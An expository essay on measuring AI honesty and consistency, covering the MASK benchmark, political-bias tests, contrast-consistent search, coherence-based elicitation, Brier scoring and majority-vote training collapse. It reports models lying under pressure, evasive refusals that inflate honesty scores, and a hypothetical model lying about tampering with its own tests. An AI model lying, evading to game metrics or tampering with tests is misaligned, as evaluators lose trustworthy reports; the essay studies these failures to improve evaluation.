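TruthfulQA (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022), an early benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, scores truth and informativeness separately. A refusal counts as true but uninformative because it contains no falsehood, so a model that refuses every question gets full marks for truth and none for informativeness. A reader who sees only the truth score can't tell this model from a knowledgeable one. Ren and colleagues also object that the benchmark mostly measures the accuracy of a model's beliefs, which a model can improve by learning more facts without becoming more honest.

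Their own benchmark, MASK, tries to separate the two by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers otherwise. Each test has a prompt that gives the model a reason to lie, such as a request to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. Other prompts ask about the same fact neutrally, usually three times and sometimes with related questions too. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. A second language model then identifies which answer, if any, the pressured reply commits the tested model to. A remark such as "some people say" doesn't count as a commitment.

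MASK counts a reply as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. If the model evades the question or has no consistent belief, MASK records this separately and doesn't count it as a lie. The headline honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of cases in which the model did not lie, so a model that always refuses would score 100%. Ren and colleagues state that they measure false statements and leave out deception by withholding. MASK also doesn't count a false "I don't know" as a lie, because it doesn't commit the model to an answer about the fact itself.

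The choice makes a large difference to the results. Ren and colleagues also published the shares of honest replies and lies, from which the other columns follow:

| Model | Honest | Neither | Lies | 1 − P(lie) | Honest share of honest replies and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 51% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 73.4% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 50.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% | 44% |
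| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 33.7% | 44.5% | 55.5% | 33% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the highest headline score of the models tested, although it was honest in only 14% of cases. In many of the other cases it probably had no belief about the fact in question, since it was right about only 23% of the facts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B have almost the same headline score, but Claude gave an honest reply more than twice as often.

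In a discussion of *The MASK Benchmark* on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised this problem and suggested comparing honest replies only with lies, as in the last column. The reader considered evasion "not obviously dishonest (nor honest)", which is a fair reason to leave it out of both counts. But under this ratio, a model that gave one honest reply and evaded everything else would score 100%. Ren and colleagues replied that they had tried excluding cases where the model had no belief, while still counting evasions in the total. In the original scoring, models trained with more computing power tended to have lower honesty scores, with a correlation of −0.60. Excluding the cases without a belief left the correlation negative but weaker, so part of the small models' advantage came from having no belief to contradict.

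Later users of the benchmark don't always make clear which score they report. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations to make it more honest, and reports that this raised the "fraction of honest answers" from Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%. Ren and colleagues had found that this model was honest in 24.7% of cases and lied in 44.9%, which gives a headline score of 55.1%. The 53.6% starting figure is much closer to that headline score than to the 24.7% of replies that were honest, so it probably includes evasions. If so, some of the improvement could come from more frequent evasion. Publishing separate figures for honest replies, evasions and lies would show whether it does.

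### Refusals in tests of political bias

The same choice arises in tests of political bias, because a model that refuses all political questions treats every side alike. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a test in late 2025, and both tests consider refusals. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts an unnecessary refusal as a form of bias. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists it as one of five forms, along with others such as one-sided coverage and the model giving its own political opinions. MediaPost reports that OpenAI found these refusals to be rare. Counting only unnecessary refusals allows for justified ones, but someone has to judge which are justified.

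Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, in which the two prompts ask for help with the same issue from opposite sides. This is a consistency check on the quality of the replies. A language model grades each pair for even-handedness, and the criterion asks whether the model engaged helpfully with both prompts as well as whether it treated them equally. Two identical refusals should therefore fail. Anthropic also reports refusals separately:

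| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 9% |

None of these models achieved its score by refusing most requests, and the least even-handed of them refused most often. A separate refusal rate is useful partly because the even-handedness score depends on the grader. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader and tried GPT-5 on a sample, and the two agreed on 92% of the pairs they both judged. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes cases in which Claude graded a pair as lacking even-handedness and GPT-5 disagreed. It suggests that Claude gave more weight to whether the two replies were comparable in substance and presentation.

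A third measure in Anthropic's test is how often a reply acknowledges opposing perspectives, with qualifications such as "however" and "although". Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its replies, the highest share of any model. A model that answered every request with "There are strong arguments on both sides, although people disagree about them" could score even higher, and a grader that looked only for explicit refusals would not flag it.

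## Requiring answers that vary and exclude something

A coverage floor excludes neither constant models nor hedges that a grader counts as answers. An evaluator needs a condition on how answers vary across questions to exclude constant models, and a condition on what each answer rules out to exclude hedges.

### Pairs of questions whose answers must differ

The simplest condition uses pairs of questions with different right answers:

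∀p ∀p′: if question(p) and question(p′) have different right answers, then answer(p) ≠ answer(p′)

Some of these pairs come from facts the evaluator knows, such as "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?" Others come from logic alone. "Is Denmark larger than Sweden?" and "Is Sweden larger than Denmark?" must have different answers unless the countries are the same size, so the evaluator can use this pair without knowing which is larger.

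A model that always says yes or always says no fails every such pair. The evaluator only compares the two replies, so it no longer matters whether "no" asserts the negation or only declines to accept the statement. She should first check that both replies are answers, since a model that hedged in two different ways would otherwise pass. She should also apply the condition only to yes-or-no answers, because a forecaster that gives 50% to both questions about the countries may not know the answer.

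A model can pass by following an irrelevant rule. Suppose it compares countries by alphabetical order instead of size, so that the country whose name comes first always counts as larger. It answers yes to "Is Denmark larger than Sweden?" and no to the reverse, and its answers differ in this way for every pair of countries, as required. Its answers also never imply that A is larger than B, B larger than C and C larger than A, because alphabetical order has no cycles.

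### Mutual information between question and answer

Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the question, without requiring any particular pair to differ. It uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If a reply takes each possible value with probability P, its entropy in bits is H = −Σ P log₂ P. A reply that never changes has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip between yes and no has an entropy of 1. With Q for the question and A for the answer, mutual information is

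I(Q; A) = H(A) − H(A given Q)

H(A) is the entropy of the answers to all the questions taken together. H(A given Q) is the entropy of the answers to a single question asked repeatedly, averaged over the questions. The difference is large when answers vary between questions but stay the same when a question is repeated.

Suppose she asks four questions equally often: "Is Paris in France?", "Is Paris in Spain?", "Is 7 prime?" and "Is 8 prime?"

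| Model | Replies | H(A) | H(A given Q) | I(Q; A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-yes | Yes, yes, yes, yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | Yes or no at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Truthful | Yes, no, yes, no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Truthful 90% of the time | Mostly yes, no, yes, no | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Always wrong | No, yes, no, yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Varied hedger | A different hedge for each | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Requiring I(Q; A) to be above 0 excludes every constant model, including the refuser. It also excludes the coin-flipper, whose answers vary at random. But a model that is always wrong scores as high as a truthful one, because swapping yes and no doesn't change the entropies. The varied hedger scores highest because it has four different replies. The evaluator should therefore measure mutual information only over real answers. She should also ask each question several times, because with one reply per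 question she can't tell the coin-flipper's random answers from consistent ones.

Answers that vary with wording can also inflate the measure. Suppose she asks each question in two wordings, and the model says yes to the first and no to the second. The mutual information is 1 bit if she counts the wordings as separate questions, but 0 if she counts them as the same question, because every question then gets a yes half the time. Grouping questions by meaning therefore lets her test for both variation and consistency across paraphrases with a single number, though that number can't show whether the model's answers are right.

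### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have faced the same problem when trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called contrast-consistent search. For each yes-or-no question q, they write two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". They give both texts to a language model, record its activations, and train a probe on them. The probe is a small classifier that turns the activations for a text into a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Nobody tells the probe which texts are true. It learns only by reducing a loss, or penalty, with two parts:

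consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is a squared version of the negation check. It is zero for a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text, as Burns and colleagues point out, so they added the confidence loss, which is 0.25 for that probe. The confidence loss would not work alone either, because it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for every text. If a probe outputs the same number k for every text, its total loss per question is (2k − 1)² + k². This has a minimum of 0.2, at k = 0.4, so no constant probe reaches zero.

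The method worked fairly well in the original tests. Across five language models and ten sets of questions, the probes averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a classifier trained with the right answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrong answers to other questions in the prompt, the accuracy of one model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's did not fall.

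### Why any yes-or-no feature reaches zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses do not single out knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

The probe's consistency loss is [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. Its confidence loss is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}², which is also 0 because h(q) is either 0 or 1. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible. To get the probe's answer to a question, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Both are h(q) here, so the answer depends only on the number of letters.

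The rule h can also be constant. If h(q) = 1 for every question, the probe gives 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", so it answers yes to every question. The confidence loss is designed to avoid one degenerate probe, which outputs 0.5 everywhere, but it permits this one because its output varies between texts.

Burns and colleagues anticipated this probe and tried to exclude it with another step. Before training, they subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text's activation, and do the same for the "No" texts. Their probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a fixed number b, and converts the total into a probability, which is above 0.5 when the total is above 0. After the subtraction, the totals average b for both the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. To answer yes to everything confidently, the probe would need positive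 totals for all the "Yes" texts and negative totals for all the "No" texts, so the two averages would differ. The subtraction therefore prevents the probe from answering yes to all its training questions, but it would also exclude a truthful probe if the right answer to all of them were yes.

A second theorem by Farquhar and colleagues shows that any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired set of answers, with no change in loss, once the confidence loss is corrected to treat outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. Replacing the probe's output p with 1 − p for both texts of a question reverses its answer to that question but changes neither the consistency loss nor the confidence loss, and this can be done for any chosen set of questions. These theorems show only that such probes exist. The loss alone doesn't determine which one training will find, and a particular kind of probe may be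 unable to represent some of them.

Experiments in the same work show that training can find the wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues took movie reviews, added the word "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest at random, and trained probes on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to judge whether each review was positive. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and in many runs they learned to tell the two words apart perfectly instead. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the random opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

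Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, partly fix this problem by sorting the prompts into clusters with similar activations, then subtracting the averages within each cluster. This removes much of the influence of an added word, because prompts with the same word tend to fall into the same cluster. With random words in the prompts, the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on the model Mistral-7B rose from about 53% to 77%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not separate what the model knows from what a character in the text believes.

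Other methods share this difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of methods on three kinds of data: data with a feature more prominent than truth, data with many more right answers of one kind than the other, and data that included questions without a well-defined answer. No method performed reliably well on any of the three. The second kind is particularly difficult for conditions that require answers to vary, because a truthful model's answers vary less on such data.

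### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a different combination of conditions. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a language model label a set of claims as true or false without any outside labels, and then trains the model on the result. For claims x₁, x₂ and so on, with labels y₁, y₂ and so on, the score of a set of labels is

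U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ given xᵢ and all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions

The first part measures mutual predictability, which is how confidently the model predicts each label after seeing all the others. The second part counts pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule. α sets the relative weight of the two parts.

Mutual predictability alone can favour giving every claim the same label. A language model that has seen 100 claims all labelled "True" will confidently predict "True" for the next one. If it predicts these constant labels with 99% confidence and truthful labels with only 80%, the constant labels score higher. The logical rules exclude this solution. In the Alpaca dataset, each claim says that one of two replies is more helpful and harmless than the other, and the rules forbid labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true.

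Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

In their example, claims 1 and 2 must have different labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Only four of the 16 possible sets of labels meet both conditions:

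| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Meets the logical rules | Labels fit a single view |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | No | Yes, "everything is true" |
| False, false, false, false | No | Yes, "everything is false" |
| True, false, false, true | Yes | No |
| False, true, true, false | Yes | No |
| False, true, false, true | Yes | Yes, honest conduct is more harmless |
| True, false, true, false | Yes | Yes, dishonest conduct is more harmless |

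The logical rules exclude the constant labels, and mutual predictability disfavours sets that mix the two views. The right labels and their exact reverse remain, and both are coherent. The language model assigns the right ones a higher probability because it was trained on a great deal of text. The method can work without being given labels for the task because the model already contains information about it.

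The logical rule is weaker for maths problems and TruthfulQA questions. It requires only that two different answers to a question not both be labelled true, so labelling every answer false satisfies it. This mattered little in practice on TruthfulQA, where Wen and colleagues found that constant labels rarely appeared even without a logical rule, though they almost always did on Alpaca. Many contradictions remained during the search despite a penalty for them, so the method repairs each one before deciding whether to keep a new label.

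With these parts together, a Llama model reached 90.9% accuracy on TruthfulQA, close to the 92.0% it reached when trained on the correct answers. Contrast-consistent search reached 63.0%. The method did no better than random guessing when Wen and colleagues arbitrarily defined the "better" poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. A coherent set of labels for the poems exists, but it reflects the model's existing standard for good poetry rather than whether a poem mentions the sun.

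### What the theory of coherence adds

In January 2026 Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offered a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a full set of answers as its log-probability under an existing model:

coherence = Σₙ log₂ P(answer n given answers 1 to n − 1)

The model predicts each answer from the earlier ones, not from all the others as in internal coherence maximization. Coherence is roughly the negative of the number of bits needed to encode the answers using the model's predictions, so the most coherent set of answers is the one the model can encode in the fewest bits.

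A constant set of answers can have a very short description. Suppose a model predicts each of 100 truthful answers with 80% confidence, so that describing them all takes about 32 bits. Suppose also that when every answer is yes, describing the first few takes 20 bits because the model assigns some of them low probability, but it then predicts each further yes with 99% confidence. Describing the whole set then takes less than 22 bits. Coherence in this sense excludes answers that don't fit together, but it doesn't necessarily exclude always answering yes.

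Something similar may have happened in preliminary experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who repeatedly replaced a small Llama model's answers to 100 maths problems with new ones chosen in light of its other answers. In early runs the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range with high coherence but poor accuracy. Drawing half of each new answer's probability from the model's original predictions reduced the collapse, and accuracy then rose from about 25% to 36% over 40 rounds. In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, they applied the same procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, and the model came to call photosynthesis "a sacred invitation".

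The main theorem applies when some right answers are available. It shows that the best available approximation to the true source of the answers gives the highest value of a particular lower bound on accuracy, among methods that favour short descriptions. For language models, Qiu and colleagues take this approximation to be a model trained on as much text as possible. They caution that the result covers only the worst case, so a method with the best lower bound may still do worse than another on typical problems. They only conjecture about when maximizing coherence alone would have the same effect. The theory makes explicit what the four claims suggested, that coherence leads towards truth only if the model used to measure it already favours truth.

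### Measuring what an answer excludes

A hedge can pass several of these conditions if a grader mistakes it for an answer. An evaluator can exclude it by measuring how many possible outcomes an answer rules out:

content = outcomes the answer excludes ÷ all possible outcomes

Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100 members. It can receive from 0 to 100 votes, so there are 101 possible outcomes.

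| Answer | Outcomes excluded | Content |
|---|---|---|
| "Possibly, possibly not" | 0 | 0% |
| "It will pass" | 51 | 50% |
| "It will get between 50 and 60 votes" | 90 | 89% |
| "It will get exactly 53 votes" | 100 | 99% |
| "It will pass and it will fail" | 101 | 100% |

Requiring content above 0 rules out the hedger, however many different hedges it uses. The always-yes model still meets the requirement, because "It will pass" excludes half the outcomes whether or not the model knows anything about the bill. The contradiction in the last row has the most content, since no outcome is compatible with it, so the evaluator also needs the no-contradiction requirement. She may want to give very unlikely outcomes less weight, because "It will get more than five votes" excludes six outcomes that nobody expected.

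A probability between 0 and 1 doesn't completely rule out either answer to a yes-or-no question, but the evaluator can use entropy to measure its content. The content of a stated probability f is 1 − H(f), where H(f) is the entropy of an event with that probability. This is 0 bits for 50%, 0.53 for 90% and 1 for 100%. The measure excludes a forecaster that always says 50%, but not one that always says 90%.

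### Whether these conditions reward overconfidence

Conditions like these may exclude honest uncertainty along with hedging, because a model can meet them more easily by claiming more than it knows. "Exactly 53 votes" has more content than "between 50 and 60", even if the model has no idea what the exact number will be. The confidence loss in contrast-consistent search has the same fault. A probe that gives 0.7 to one answer and 0.3 to the other has a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, even if those probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty, and it can reduce the loss to zero by giving 1 and 0 instead.

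Proper scoring rules offer a reply. These are scores for stated probabilities that a forecaster can expect to do best on by stating what it really believes. The Brier score is one of them. If a forecaster states a probability f, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the penalty is (f − y)². Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is b. Its expected penalty is

b(1 − f)² + (1 − b)f² = (f − b)² + b(1 − b)

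The second term doesn't depend on f, and the first is smallest when f = b. A forecaster that believes the probability is 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it hedges at 50% and 0.30 if it says 100%. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty is the distance between f and y, the same forecaster can expect 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so that score rewards overconfidence.

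The average Brier score can be split into parts that distinguish a useful forecaster from a safe one. Group the questions by the probability the forecaster stated, and let r be the share of events in a group that happened. Let R be the base rate, which is the share that happened over all the questions. Then

average Brier score = average of (f − r)² − average of (r − R)² + R(1 − R)

The first part is the calibration error. It is zero if, for example, 60% of the events given a probability of 60% happen. The second part is the resolution, which is large if the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the questions. The formula follows because the average penalty within a group is (f − r)² + r(1 − r), by the same algebra as before, and the average of r(1 − r) over all the questions is R(1 − R) minus the resolution.

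Suppose 30 out of 100 events happen. A forecaster with good information could split the 100 events into a group of 40, of which 24 happen, and a group of 60, of which 6 happen.

| Forecaster | States for the 40 and the 60 | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 60% and 10% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Base-rate | 30% and 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
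| Always-50% | 50% and 50% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reversed | 10% and 60% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

The base-rate forecaster would pass a test of calibration alone with full marks, but it has zero resolution because it assigns every event the same probability. If the evaluator includes the negation of every question, exactly half the answers are yes, so always-50% becomes the base-rate forecaster and is perfectly calibrated too. Requiring some resolution excludes both, but not the reversed forecaster, which separates the events well but assigns higher probabilities to the less likely ones. Requiring a better Brier score than the base-rate forecaster's excludes all four of the others.

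The overconfident forecaster has the same information as the informed one, and its answers have more content, but its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the forecaster who always states the base rate. This answers the objection wherever the evaluator knows the outcomes. If she doesn't, she can't compute the score, and she can't distinguish the overconfident forecaster from one that is certain and right.

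### A complete, varied, coherent and false set of answers

A model could answer every question according to a detailed possible world that differs from the real one. If the bill fails in that world, the model answers that it will fail, however the question is worded, and answers "no" when asked whether it will pass. Any probabilities it gives are all 0% or 100%, and they satisfy all ten checks that Paleka and colleagues used because they describe one possible world. The model has full coverage, its answers vary with the meaning of the question, and each answer excludes something. A probe that gave the same answers would have zero loss in contrast-consistent search.

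No condition that ignores the facts can exclude this model without also excluding an honest one. Such a condition depends only on the questions, the logical relations between them and the model's answers. If the imagined world were real, a truthful and knowledgeable model would give exactly these answers, and it should pass. A condition that passes that model also passes this one, even though this one's answers are false.

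The inversion problem in contrast-consistent search is a simpler case. The method's loss doesn't determine whether a high output means true or false, and Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate. They note that conjunctions could settle this in principle. "A and B" is true only if both parts are, so reversing every answer, including those to conjunctions, breaks the rule. But a model that reverses its answers to basic questions and then works out conjunctions from those reversed answers will obey it.

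False but coherent answers can be plausible ones, such as the beliefs of a character the model is imitating. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more consistency conditions won't solve this, since a character's beliefs can be consistent too. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that answers could also reflect how commonly people believe a statement. A popular misconception may fit quite well with the beliefs that support it.

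Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that most false systems of belief are less coherent under a model trained on a large amount of text, because they conflict with what the model has learned. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. A very small model rated the deceptive solutions more plausible individually, but the honest solutions in a group raised one another's probability more. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 was told to be "incorrect but convincing", not to make the false solutions fit together. Qiu and colleagues also accept that their method may settle on coherent falsehoods if the model used to measure coherence gives the truth no higher probability than an average set of its own answers.

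Facts can come indirectly from that model's training data or directly from questions with known answers. Either source can exclude a world that differs from the real one in many obvious ways. Neither helps much against a model that answers falsely only about whether it has tampered with its own tests and about the few other things that would reveal the tampering.

| Condition | Formula | Excludes | Still permits | Needs known answers |
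|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must-differ pairs | answer(p) ≠ answer(p′) | Always-yes and always-no | Answers that follow alphabetical order | Only for pairs based on facts |
| Mutual information | H(A) − H(A given Q) > 0 | Constant models and the coin-flipper | A model that is always wrong | No |
| Contrast-consistent search | Consistency loss + confidence loss = 0 | A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything | A probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions | No |
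| Internal coherence maximization | α × predictability − contradictions, as high as possible | The same label for both claims in an opposite pair | Coherent false labels that the model finds likely | No, but relies on what the model has learned |
| Coherence optimization | Log-probability of all the answers together, as high as possible | Answers that fit together poorly | Always-yes, if its description is short enough | No, but relies on what the model has learned |
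| Content | Outcomes excluded ÷ possible outcomes > 0 | The hedger | Always-yes and overconfident answers | No |
| Resolution | Average of (r − R)² > 0 | The base-rate forecaster | The reversed forecaster | Yes |
| Brier score | Average of (f − y)² < R(1 − R) | The base-rate, overconfident and reversed forecasters in the example | False answers to questions whose outcomes are unknown | Yes |

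## Training on agreement and the drift to a single answer

A consistency requirement does more harm when a developer uses it to produce a model than when an evaluator uses it to check one. An automatic search for a system that meets a requirement does not favor useful systems, and it will return a degenerate one if that is easier to find. Hardware engineers encountered this problem with programs that build circuits from specifications. A similar problem arises when developers train language models to give consistent answers.

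### Building a circuit from its specification

In reactive synthesis, an engineer writes a specification in temporal logic, and a program constructs a system that satisfies it. In the version called bounded synthesis, she also limits the number of states, so she can ask for the smallest system that works. Suppose she wants an arbiter for two users and writes three conditions:

□(request₁ → ◇grant₁)

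□(request₂ → ◇grant₂)

□ not (grant₁ and grant₂)

The smallest arbiter that the synthesis program PARTY finds has two states. It alternates between them forever, issuing the first grant in one and the second in the other, regardless of the requests. It works like the rotating arbiter described earlier, except that nobody chose the rotation. The specification didn't require grants to depend on requests.

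An extension to PARTY adds that demand. It makes the same replacements as a vacuity check, and requires an interesting witness against each of the stronger specifications that result. Replacing request₁ with true, for example, gives □◇grant₁, so the arbiter must have at least one run in which the first user's grants eventually stop. With φ for the specification and ψ for the part replaced, the program looks for a system that satisfies

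(∀p: φ holds in p) and, for each ψ, (∃p: the strengthened φ fails in p)

Non-vacuous consistency needs this same mixture of "for all" and "there exists". Every arbiter already has some of the witnesses. For example, replacing grant₁ with false gives "the first user never makes a request", which is false in some run of every arbiter because arbiters don't control their users. Only the witnesses that restrict the arbiter's own outputs improve the design.

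Requiring only one witness for each part is still a weak requirement. An arbiter could withhold needless grants for one sequence of requests and rotate grants for all the others. The extension therefore also compares systems. One system is less vacuous than another if it produces an interesting witness for every input sequence that the other does, and for at least one more. The program can search repeatedly for a less vacuous system until it finds no better one within the size limit. For the two-user arbiter, four states are enough for the best possible result, in which the arbiter eventually stops issuing grants to any user who stops making requests.

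All this is meant to get closer to what the engineer intended, which is hard to test directly. The extension was therefore tested on complete specifications of three arbiters, with some conditions deleted from each before the program ran. All three resulting circuits satisfied their original specifications, including the deleted conditions. The arbiter meant to answer each request at the next step took three rounds of improvement. The one whose deleted conditions banned needless grants took four, and the one that has to keep a grant on for as long as the request lasts took one.

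These results are encouraging, but they come from three small circuits of the same kind. The method looks for runs without needless grants, so a deleted ban on needless grants is also easy for it to recover. The researchers stress that recovery isn't guaranteed.

Some specifications have no least vacuous system. Suppose a grant must eventually occur if a request stays on forever. A circuit can wait up to ten steps to see whether the request stops, and issue a grant only if it doesn't. A circuit that waits eleven steps avoids a needless grant in one more case, but it needs another state to count the extra step. Waiting forever would break the specification, so there is an endless series of larger and less vacuous circuits.

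Other specifications have several best solutions that can't be ranked. Suppose a request must turn on two lights at the next step, and at least one of them must be on at that step even without a request. When no request comes, the circuit can leave either light off, but not both. Either choice makes one light depend on the request, and neither circuit is less vacuous than the other, so the engineer has to choose between them.

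### A reward for agreeing with the majority

Reinforcement learning also trains a model to meet a requirement. A program gives each of the model's answers a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For maths, developers usually compute the reward by comparing each answer with a known solution. A majority-vote reward needs no known solutions. The model answers each question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and each answer earns 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't.

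Take a question about the speed of a car that covers 120 kilometres in an hour and a half. The right answer is 80. The table shows some groups of eight answers, which is the group size in Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

| Eight answers | Label | Average reward | Right answers | Rewards that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 five times, 180 twice, 120 once | 80 | 0.63 | 5 | 8 of 8 |
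| 180 five times, 80 twice, 120 once | 180 | 0.63 | 2 | 1 of 8 |
| 80 eight times | 80 | 1 | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 180 eight times | 180 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 8 |
| 180 twice, and six other wrong answers once each | 180 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 of 8 |

The average reward is the number of votes for the most common answer, divided by eight. It reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when all eight votes go to the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

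The usual training method scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the first group the average is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each 80 scores about +0.77 and each of the other answers scores about −1.29. Training then makes 80 more likely and the other answers less likely. In the second group the same scores push the model towards 180. When all eight answers agree, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing more from that question, so training can't correct a mistake the model always makes.

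### Why the most common answer takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state this drift as a proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. If training maximizes the majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up certain of it and receives the full reward.

Training on majority votes causes drift because the leading answer wins a vote more often than the model gives it. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and the model gives the first 60% of the time. In a vote among three sampled answers, the first wins with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. If each round of training moved the model's probability to the chance of winning such a vote, the leading answer would go from 60% to 65%, 72%, 80%, 90% and 97% in five rounds. If that answer is wrong, the model's accuracy on the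 question would fall from 40% to 3%. Real training doesn't move in such regular steps.

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving far from the original model, which keeps the probability of y* slightly below 1. If the label stays the same throughout and the penalty has weight β, the optimal model under the objective that Zhang, Yao and colleagues use multiplies the original odds of y* by e^(1/β). With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% ends at about 64%. With β = 0.001, a typical value, its odds grow by a factor of e^1000, so the penalty barely limits the increase.

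### One answer per question or one answer to everything

The proposition concerns a single question. A model that settled each question separately in this way would give the same answer every time it saw a given question, but could still answer different questions differently. It would be a constant model only if it settled on the same answer to every question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues mention this extreme case, in which a model replies 0 to every maths problem and wins every vote.

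The majority-vote reward doesn't distinguish these outcomes, but mutual information does. The next table covers a hypothetical case with four questions, each with a different right answer, none of them 0. The untrained model answers each question correctly half the time and otherwise replies 0.

| Model | Average reward | Accuracy | H(A) | H(A given Q) | I(Q; A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
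| Always right | 1 | 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A different fixed mistake for each question | 1 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 to everything | 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a model settles on one answer for each question, the mutual information between questions and answers can rise, from 1 bit to 2 in this example, because the answers stop varying at random. It falls to zero if the model gives the same answer to every question. The reward rises to 1 in every case, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell which has happened.

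A model could plausibly reach the last row through hard questions, even though a single 0 among seven matching answers earns nothing. The model's answers to hard questions scatter, so two matching answers may be enough to win, as in the last group of eight above. If the model tends to write 0 when it is stuck, 0 will often win on these questions, and training will make it more likely there. The same parameters produce the answers to every question, so the habit can spread to questions that the model could have solved. By then, writing 0 also has an advantage over calculating the answer, because calculation sometimes goes wrong and so rarely produces eight identical answers.

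### Collapse in experiments

Rahman and colleagues compared rewards based on known answers, majority vote and the model's own confidence, using 1,024 training questions. They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths and science and tested them on separate benchmarks. With the majority vote, only the maths-specialized Qwen models improved, although the general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while before collapsing after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting.

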